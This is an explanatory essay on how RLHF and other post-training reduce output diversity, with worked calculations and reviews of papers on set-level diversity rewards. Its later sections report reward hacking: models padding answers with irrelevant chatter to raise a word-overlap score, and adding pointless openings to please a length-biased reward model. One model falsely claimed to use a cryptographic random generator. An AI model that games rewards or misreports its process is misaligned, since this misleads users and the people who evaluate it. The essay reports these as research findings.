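*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-penalized optimum gives every answer some probability if the starting model did, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof only rules out a probability of exactly zero, which is weak protection. At β = 0.05, each of the nine other answers has a positive probability, but a user would have to ask about 400 times on average to see a particular one.

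### Equal rewards keep the starting proportions

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

p*(y) / p*(z) = (p₀(y) / p₀(z)) × exp((r(y) − r(z)) / β).

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the ratio stays at its starting value, whatever the value of β. Suppose a starting model gives each of ten good answers 5% of the time and nonsense the other half. If the good answers have equal rewards and nonsense scores far lower, training removes the nonsense and raises each good answer to 10%, so the model keeps all its diversity among the good answers even though the ratings didn't measure diversity.

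Rating outputs one at a time therefore doesn't by itself make a model lose diversity, but it does mean that training won't restore diversity the model has already lost. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one of two equally rewarded answers started about 15 times as likely as the other, and training left that ratio unchanged.

An answer that starts out ten times less likely than another becomes equally likely if its reward is higher by β log 10, where β is the strength of the penalty. That difference is 2.3 at β = 1 but only about 0.12 at β = 0.05. When the penalty is weak, a slight preference among raters can therefore preserve a rare answer or eliminate a common one.

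### What the training algorithm adds

The formula describes the optimal distribution, which a real training run may not reach. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained to maximize average reward routinely end up producing only a few outcomes, even when others are about equally good. The paper attributes the pressure toward collapse to the objective itself, rather than to too little exploration or too weak a penalty, as researchers often do. It argues that a KL penalty only counteracts that pressure.

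A small calculation shows how an algorithm can favor one of two equally good answers. Suppose a model has one adjustable score per answer and turns these scores into probabilities in the usual way, by exponentiating and rescaling them. Ordinary gradient ascent on the average reward R changes each score at a rate of p(y)(r(y) − R). For two answers with the same reward r, the logarithm of their probability ratio then changes at a rate of

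(p(y) − p(z)) × (r − R).

While the model still gives some worse answers, a good answer's rating r is above the average rating R, and training increases the ratio of the more common good answer to the less common one. If the model starts with two equally good answers at 20% and 10% and a bad one at 70%, the good answers reach about 92% and 7% by the time the bad one has fallen to 1%. At their original 2:1 ratio, they would have reached 66% and 33%.

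Raters had no preference between the two good answers in this example, so the narrowing came entirely from the algorithm. With a KL penalty, continued training would eventually pull the two answers' probabilities back toward their starting ratio. Real language models share their parameters among all answers, which makes the effect harder to predict than in this calculation.

### A preference for familiar text

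Raters may not be indifferent between equally good answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favor familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to believe statements that are easy to process. In their model, the reward is an answer's true quality, t(y), plus a bonus for text that the starting model considers likely:

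r(y) = t(y) + α log p₀(y).

Putting this reward into the KL-penalized optimum gives

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(t(y)/β) exp((α/β) log p₀(y)) = p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(t(y)/β).

When α is positive, the exponent 1 + α/β is above 1, so among answers of equal quality, training has the same effect as lowering the temperature of whole-text sampling to 1/(1 + α/β). Suppose the starting model gives one answer 19% of the time and nine others 9% each, all equally good. An exponent of 2 raises the most likely answer to 33%, and an exponent of 5 raises it to 82%. If all ten had started out equally likely, the bias would not have changed their probabilities, because it only amplifies existing differences.

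To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated single responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and found that the more predictable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Using two large base models to measure predictability, they estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

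These estimates need to be converted before they go in the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues measured log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, a per-token weight of 0.57 is a whole-answer weight of 0.0057. If the rewards are on the same scale, the exponent at β = 0.05 is then about 1.11, which corresponds to a whole-text temperature of 0.9. Using 0.57 without converting it would give an exponent of 12.4. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size in a real training run is much less certain.

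Two equally correct responses can also differ in clarity or coherence, so some of the measured preference may be for better writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini had this problem when they tried to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. They scored eight pairs themselves without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic. The sample is tiny and half of the pairs were chosen to be extreme, but it shows how hard it is to separate a bias toward familiar text from a reasonable dislike of errors.

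If training passed the bias on to models that act as judges, a developer who used those judges to produce more training data would strengthen the bias with each round. In the main experiment, the judges' preference for predictable stories barely grew, and the data rule out growth of more than about 5 percentage points even for pairs with a large difference in predictability. This evidence is limited to ten prompts and small models. It also doesn't cover human raters, whose ratings Zhang and colleagues studied, so the two results are compatible.

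### Raters who want different things

Disagreement between raters can also turn into a loss of diversity, even if nobody is biased. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B and the rest prefer B. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this split into a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the best distribution depends on β as follows:

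| β | Share of answer A | Share of answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

At β = 1, the model happens to reproduce the split in the population. With a weaker penalty, the minority almost never gets its preferred answer. A 60–40 vote produces the same reward gap whether everyone found the two answers nearly equal and wavered between them or 40% of people strongly disliked A. In the first case, losing B would do little harm.

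Jiang and colleagues collected the ratings for *Artificial Hivemind* to study this kind of disagreement. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers. This gave 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. Other preference datasets often have about three raters per item, too few to distinguish a split population from a noisy one. With 25 raters, the disagreement was clear, and for some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly over all the options.

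The researchers then compared the average human scores with automatic scores from six highly ranked reward models and four LLM judges, and with perplexity scores from 56 language models. The automatic scores tracked the human averages less closely when the comparison included only answers of similar quality, or only the answers that raters disagreed about most.

Part of this decline is statistically expected. When the human averages lie close together, random error makes up more of the remaining differences, so the correlation falls for almost any predictor. The decline is still a serious problem for training, because a reward model must score every answer. If it mistakenly scores one of ten equally popular answers 0.3 higher than the others, the optimum is the same as if raters really preferred that answer. At β = 0.05, this error removes nearly all of the model's variety.

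Hiring more raters would reduce such errors, but it would not protect the minority in the 60–40 example, where the reward accurately summarizes the vote. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier work showing that pooling raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, an election method that ranks candidates by how well they do on average against the others. Ranking by average popularity is a sensible way to choose one winner, but a model that answers millions of people doesn't have to choose only one.

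### Early evidence from RLHF

The models that Hashimoto and colleagues found "always diverse" under direct sampling had no preference-based training. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran an early systematic test of what such training changes. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model for summarizing Reddit posts and following instructions. For summaries, they trained the reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and then ran PPO with β = 0.05.

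GPT-4, in place of human raters, compared each model's outputs with reference answers. To measure diversity, the researchers drew 16 outputs at temperature 1 for each of 500 prompts and compared their wording, their meaning and how often they contradicted each other. RLHF models scored higher than supervised fine-tuned models, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, but their answers to the same prompt were substantially less diverse. On some measures, their answers to different prompts were also more alike.

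Skobelev and colleagues note that the loss of diversity appeared in summarization, but the same study found no meaningful difference for instruction following.

Kirk and colleagues also included best-of-N sampling, which uses a reward model without further training the language model. It draws N answers, here 16, and returns the one with the highest reward. If ten answers are equally likely, 16 draws include the highest-reward answer 81% of the time. Choosing by reward can therefore narrow the outputs even when the model's distribution stays the same.

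### Locating the loss by training stage

More recent models are trained in several stages, so comparing the first and last versions can't show which stage caused a loss of diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, an earlier attempt to separate the effects of the stages, found that supervised and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions and of finished outputs in different ways.

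*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* gives a more detailed breakdown for Olmo 3, whose developers released a version after every training stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, drawing 16 outputs per prompt. The two main training paths produced Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. A third group of models skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, but it aims for the same KL-penalized optimum as RLHF.

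The table gives the average change in diversity of meaning at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Training path | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Preference training accounts for about a third of the loss of diversity in Instruct and almost none in Think. The researchers think this is because Think had little diversity left to lose after supervised training on two models' answers. When both answers in a pair are close to what the model already writes, training on that pair changes the model little. A GPT model judged some of the pairs used for Instruct, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of human ratings.

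Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes and was not worth keeping. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers remeasured diversity among correct outputs only. About 83% of the drop remained on a test of following precise instructions, and 57% to 64% remained in mathematics. Less than 10% remained on one programming test, so nearly all the lost variety there consisted of different mistakes.

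Stories have no correct answers, so the same method can't show how much of their 63% loss of diversity was errors and how much was good ideas. The estimated effective number of distinct stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but a measure based on distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for Think. The trained model told more similar stories in more varied wording, so a developer who monitored only the wording would have reported a large gain in diversity.

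Turning off Think's written reasoning made its answers less accurate, and it did not restore diversity on most tasks. Diversity recovered slightly on stories.

### Collapse without preference ratings, and its opposite

Some loss of diversity comes from training that involves no ratings. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked models to write stories and used an LLM to label features such as the setting, genre and main character's name. Larger base models in the Qwen and Llama families wrote more varied stories, but among the developers' own instruction-tuned versions, larger models generally wrote less varied ones.

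The companies' versions had gone through more than one kind of training, so that comparison doesn't isolate a cause. In the researchers' own supervised training runs, models that fitted the example answers more closely wrote less varied stories, and adding more examples of the same kind reduced the variety further. A larger model can copy a narrow collection of examples more exactly, which would explain why size stopped helping.

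Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating a user's turn from the model's made answers to open-ended prompts more alike, even at a high sampling temperature.

Trained models can also vary more than people do. Skobelev and colleagues compared the structural similarity of solutions to programming problems written by four instruction-tuned models and by people. On average, two solutions by the same model were between 0.74 and 1.64 times as similar as two human solutions, depending on the model. A ratio below 1 means the model varied more than people did. Further training on human solutions moved the ratios toward 1, whether they started above or below it. Most of the same models had varied too little on survey questions, so neither the model nor the training method alone determines whether outputs vary too much or too little.

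A model with a narrow output distribution may still be able to describe the alternatives. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models that were asked to pick at random from several equally likely options. They picked the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some questions, the odds favoring the chosen option over the others were more than a million to one, and doubling the temperature would still leave them at about a thousand to one. The paper traces the problem to instruction training, since the models could describe the distribution they failed to sample from.

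Zhang and colleagues asked models for five jokes with a probability for each, instead of a single joke. On creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Models asked directly for a US state mostly answered California or Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for a distribution instead, its probabilities were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text. At least in these cases, training had changed which answer came first more than it had removed the others.

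### Choosing models by win rate

Developers also use ratings to decide which model to keep, and this selection can reduce diversity even if they train each version cautiously. Suppose a developer trains three versions of the model in the example with ten equally likely answers, with β at 1, 0.1 and 0.05, and has raters compare each with the starting model.

| Version | Average reward above the lowest | Win rate against the starting model | Effective number of answers |
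|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.03 | 50% | 10 |
| β = 1 | 0.04 | 50.2% | 9.9 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.21 | 54.4% | 2.1 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.29 | 56.5% | 1.0 |

The effective number is one divided by the chance that two outputs match. The version with the highest reward and win rate has lost almost every output except the favorite. Its win rate would put it about 46 Elo points ahead of the starting model on a public leaderboard. Every metric that developers normally watch would have improved, and the improvements would be real, because raters do like the favorite slightly more.

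The trade-off in Olmo 3 was similar, but the gain in quality was much larger, since Think and Instruct won nearly every story comparison with the base model. The models trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all the base model's diversity but won only about half of their comparisons. A developer who wanted the best single story would be right to choose Think or Instruct, but the win rate doesn't measure the loss of diversity, which matters to someone who wants ten different stories.

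Developers also use ratings of single outputs to choose β, the strength of the KL penalty. Kirk and colleagues used β = 0.05 because earlier researchers had, and because their own early experiments suggested that it balanced performance well against overoptimization, which means raising the reward model's score past the point where real quality improves. Performance and overoptimization both concern the quality of single outputs. If the reward model were perfect, there would be no overoptimization, and developers would lose that reason for keeping β high.

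Repeated training can have the same effect as a low β. Suppose a developer trains the ten-answer model with β = 1, which barely changes it, and then uses the result as the starting model for another round with the same rewards. Each round multiplies the favorite's advantage by e^0.3, so ten rounds have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1, and 20 have the same effect as one at β = 0.05. After 20 rounds, the favorite makes up 98% of the outputs. Comparing each version only with the previous one would make the loss of diversity look small every time, so the developer would need to compare each version's diversity with the original model's.

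## Giving each output credit for the diversity of a set

A developer who wants training to preserve variety could score whole sets of outputs instead of single ones. But training raises or lowers the probability of each output separately, so each output needs its own score. Suppose a model is asked five times for a metaphor about time, and it writes "time is a river" four times and "time is a weaver" once. The set should get a low diversity score, but giving that score to all five outputs would penalize "time is a weaver" because the model repeated "time is a river".

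Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) worked out a solution in *Sample What You Say* for prompts that specify how often each answer should appear. Each prompt describes a distribution, such as a biased coin or the results of an opinion poll, and asks the model for one random draw from it.

### Why a shared score gives no signal

They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable. If two of five answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.4. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.6, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.4.

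Suppose all five answers receive the set's diversity score, say 0.3. The average is also 0.3, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens with any other shared score, however well it measures diversity. When Arabi and colleagues tried this for ten training steps, the computed update was zero at every step.

A group's score is still informative relative to the scores of other groups. The researchers therefore split 256 answers to one prompt into four subgroups of 64, scored each subgroup by how closely it matched the target, and subtracted the average of the four scores from each. This produces a signal, but all 64 answers in a subgroup get the same credit or blame, even those that made the mix worse. On most of the training distributions, the typical error was about the same after training as before.

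The subgroup score also has a bias like the one that Frongillo and colleagues found in a simple comparison of observed and reference shares. Suppose the target gives one answer 90% of the time and divides the other 10% equally among 64 rare answers. In samples of 64, a perfect model's average total variation distance from the target is 0.106 because of chance. A collapsed model that always gives the common answer has a distance of exactly 0.100, so it gets the better score.

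### Comparing each answer with the others

For a better reward, write p(y) for the model's probability of giving the answer y and q(y) for the target probability. The squared distance between the two distributions is

Σ (p(y) − q(y))².

This distance changes with p(y) at a rate of 2(p(y) − q(y)). To reduce it, training should reward answers the model gives too rarely and penalize those it gives too often, in proportion to the gap. The ideal reward for y is therefore 2(q(y) − p(y)).

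The model's true probability p(y) is usually unknown, but the rest of the group provides an estimate. The reward that Arabi and colleagues used is

2 × (target probability of the answer − its share among the other answers in the group).

Suppose 70% of people answer "yes" to a survey question and 30% answer "no". A model answers the same question five times, giving four "yes" answers and one "no".

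| Answer | Target | Share among the other four | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each "yes" | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| The "no" | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

GRPO subtracts the average reward, 0.04, to get the advantages in the last column. "No" becomes more probable and "yes" less probable. The researchers proved that, before this subtraction, the average update moves the model in exactly the direction that reduces the squared distance fastest.

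When the reward measures how common an answer is in its group, it leaves that answer out of the count because every answer matches itself. In a group of five, a lone "no" makes up 20% of the group even if the model says "no" only once in a thousand attempts. The other four answers are independent draws, so on average their share of "no" answers equals the model's true probability of saying "no". Counting the answer itself makes rare answers look too common and pushes the model toward less varied answers.

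Subtracting the group average similarly pushes the model toward fewer different answers, because that average depends partly on the answer being scored. According to the researchers' formulas, the training target with groups of five would be 77% "yes" instead of 70%, and including each answer in its own count would raise it to 83%. With groups of 64, the size they used, the targets would be 70.3% and 70.6%.

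If all five answers are "yes", each gets a reward of −0.6 and every advantage is zero again. A completely collapsed model therefore gets no training signal from this method either, whatever the group size, because training can't reward an answer that never appears. Larger groups do help if the model still produces some variety. If 1% of its answers are "no", about 95% of groups of five contain only "yes", compared with 53% of groups of 64.

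The size of the gap matters as well as its direction. Arabi and colleagues tested a version of the reward that reflected only whether each answer was too common or too rare. With groups of 64, an answer that should appear once in 1,000 draws counted as too rare on average until its probability reached about 1.1%, eleven times its target. On distributions with many rare answers, the typical error ended at 0.60 with this version and 0.10 with the full reward.

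### Results when the target is given

The model was Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small. Before training, it could usually name the distribution in a prompt and state its parameters, but it couldn't sample from it. When told that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 68%. Training reduced this to 4%, still eight times the correct value.

The table shows the median error before and after training, measured by total variation distance. The researchers subtracted the error that a perfect sampler would show by chance, so zero is ideal. The first three rows come from training on standard distributions, such as coins and binomials, and the first two of these rows leave out the family with the most rare outcomes. The last two rows come from separate runs trained on poll questions and draws of colored balls.

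| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions used in training | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Same families, new parameters | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| New families of distributions | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| New poll questions | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Book preferences of demographic groups, a new task | 0.48 | 0.15 |

The poll prompts stated the percentages, so the model had to follow a given distribution rather than estimate what people think. When the researchers removed the percentages from the poll and ball prompts, training still reduced the error from 0.31 to 0.11, which is promising for simulated surveys.

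The case for individual credit is weaker on new families of distributions. Across five group sizes, the individual reward removed 34% to 39% of the error and the shared subgroup score removed 25% to 31%, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. All the tasks had short answers from a finite set of outcomes, so the experiments don't show how the method would work for essays or stories.

When Arabi and colleagues rewarded a model for entropy and valid answers without giving it a target, its median error on the training distributions rose from 0.48 before training to 0.66 after. Some targets require less randomness than the model already has, such as the coin that almost always lands tails. On the hardest binomial and Poisson distributions, the untrained model's draws were typically at least seven times as spread out as they should have been.

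### Crediting what an answer adds to a set

Open-ended prompts have no target distribution. Nobody can list every good metaphor for time, let alone say how often each should appear. A training signal for such prompts has to reward differences between the answers directly, which requires a measure of similarity.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, give each answer credit for what it adds to the set's variety. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, provides a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of answers. If m(y) is the average similarity between y and the other answers in a set S, the set's diversity is

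D(S) = average of −log(1 + m(y)).

This is 0 if the answers have nothing in common and about −0.69 if they are all the same. The credit for y is the diversity of the full set, D(S), minus the diversity of the set without y.

Suppose identical metaphors have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0. The set of four rivers and one weaver then has a diversity of −0.45. Without the weaver it would be −0.69, so the weaver's credit is about +0.25. Without one of the rivers it would be −0.38, so each river's credit is about −0.06. The algorithm multiplies these credits by a chosen weight and adds them to the ordinary advantages. Because the credits differ within the group, they don't cancel as a shared score does.

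The diversity credit does not depend on whether an answer is good. If every answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, the ordinary advantages are zero and only the diversity credit remains, so training favors the most unusual mistake. This may help exploration, since an unusual attempt might lead to a solution. It is riskier for stories or advice, where no program can check the answer.

Li and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and number puzzles. In one puzzle experiment with groups of seven, the model trained with this method found at least two different correct solutions to 415 problems, compared with 351 after ordinary GRPO. Li and colleagues also reported more varied mathematics solutions, but they relied on an LLM to judge the variety.

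### Paying for diversity only above a quality threshold

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a method called MoDA, which gives a diversity bonus only to answers that pass a quality test. The title refers to the prompt "Name a shade of blue", for which the trained model produced 40 different shades in 100 attempts, compared with 18 for the original model. The bonus works as follows:

1. Before training, the original model answers each prompt five times, and a reward model scores the answers.
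2. The quality threshold for that prompt is the lowest of the five scores plus a chosen fraction of the gap between the average and the highest.
3. During training, the model writes six answers, each with a different instruction, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6".
4. Each answer that reaches the threshold earns a bonus based on its distance from the most similar of the other five. An answer below the threshold earns no bonus.
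5. The algorithm adds a separate reward for quality and subtracts penalties for excessive length, switching languages and formatting problems.

Step 4 compares each answer only with the one most similar to it, so a single outlier can't raise the credit given to the rest. In a set of five river answers and one weaver answer, each river answer has an identical match and gets no credit. Averaging over all the other answers would give each river answer some credit for differing from the weaver answer.

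The threshold can be below the average of the original scores. If the five original scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the chosen fraction is one half, the average is 4 and the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 3. The threshold still made a large difference in the experiments. When training rewarded only diversity, the model's average accuracy on seven general tests fell to 10.7% under the role instructions. Adding quality and diversity together without a threshold gave 68.0% when diversity had a weight of 1, but 5.7% at a weight of 10 and 5.4% at 100. MoDA, which also used a weight of 100 but applied the threshold, scored 71.6%.

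The threshold is only as reliable as the reward model it depends on. The reward model in these experiments tended to favor long answers, and a GLM model learned to add pointless openings such as "As a model...". The GLM model's quality score on NoveltyBench, the benchmark that groups distinct outputs, fell from 4.14 to 2.70, and removing the openings recovered only part of the loss. A Qwen model that wrote out its reasoning became far more diverse on the same benchmark, but its quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

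One published example shows how weaker answers can pass a threshold. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The trained model gave six different books, but one of them, the crime novel *The Night Fire*, is a doubtful answer to the question. Four of the six titles also contained "night" or "midnight", so the training seems to have introduced a new kind of repetition.

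Mild repetition rarely shows up in a group of six outputs, just as it rarely does in the small sets that raters see, so the reward does little to correct it.

### How models game word overlap

Word overlap is the simplest measure of difference, but models can exploit it easily. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested a reward based on word overlap in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025). They multiplied each answer's quality score by the share of its four-token sequences that appeared in no other answer in the group.

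On mathematics problems, the model often raised this share by switching languages or adding irrelevant comments. In one case, it gave its final answer, then discussed what it had learned, suggested similar problems and rated the difficulty. If 40 of the 100 four-token sequences in a correct solution are unique, its diversity score is 0.4. Adding 100 unique sequences of chatter raises the score to 140/200, or 0.7, without changing the solution. The quality score can't prevent this, because the final answer is still correct. Average accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5%, slightly below the 23.4% from training on correctness alone.

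For open-ended prompts, Li and colleagues compared word overlap with a classifier that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. With the classifier, an answer's diversity score was the share of the other answers that differed from it in meaning. In the set of four rivers and one weaver, each river answer would score 0.25 and the weaver answer would score 1.

| Llama model with 8 billion parameters | Win rate with an LLM judge | Distinct answers per prompt |
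|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 5.3 |
| Trained on quality alone | 57% | 2.1 |
| Quality × word overlap | 66% | 3.6 |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 65% | 5.5 |

The judge rated the last two models almost equally, although one gave about 50% more distinct answers. The win rates and the counts of distinct answers came from different prompts, but the pattern is what we would expect from the linearity proof.

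A classifier of meaning doesn't guarantee good variety either. When a larger Llama model trained this way picked a number from 1 to 100, its four published answers were 53, 73, 67 and 53, while the original model had picked 53 every time. Three of the trained model's four answers included the claim that it had used a cryptographically strong random number generator, although it was only generating text. The reward model evidently didn't penalize such claims enough to stop them.

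### What people would need to judge

When a prompt has a finite set of answers, people need to choose a target for how often the model gives each one. A poll can measure how often each answer occurs in a population, but someone still has to decide which population the model should represent.

Open-ended prompts require judgments of both quality and variety. Ratings of single answers can train the reward model that measures quality. To measure variety, people can label pairs of answers as the same or different in meaning. Li and colleagues trained their classifier for open-ended prompts on existing labels of this kind. On 100 held-out pairs, classifiers of this kind agreed with people more often than GPT-4o and o1-mini did.

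Neither kind of label measures how much quality people would give up for more variety. In SetPO and MoDA, the developer sets this tradeoff by choosing a weight. People could set it instead by comparing two sets of answers to the same prompt and picking the one they prefer. A reward model could learn from these choices to give a whole set S a score V(S). As in SetPO, each answer's credit could then be V(S) minus the score of the set without that answer.

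That credit depends on the effect of a single answer, so raters would need to compare some sets that differ by only one answer. These comparisons would probably be the hardest to judge, since the best evidence that people can rate sets reliably comes from sets with very different levels of diversity. The question raters are asked would also matter, because someone who plans to use one answer may prefer the set with the best single answer, while someone collecting ideas may prefer the set with the most good ones.

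None of the methods described here learns from people's preferences between whole sets, and it is unclear whether anyone has collected such preferences for training.
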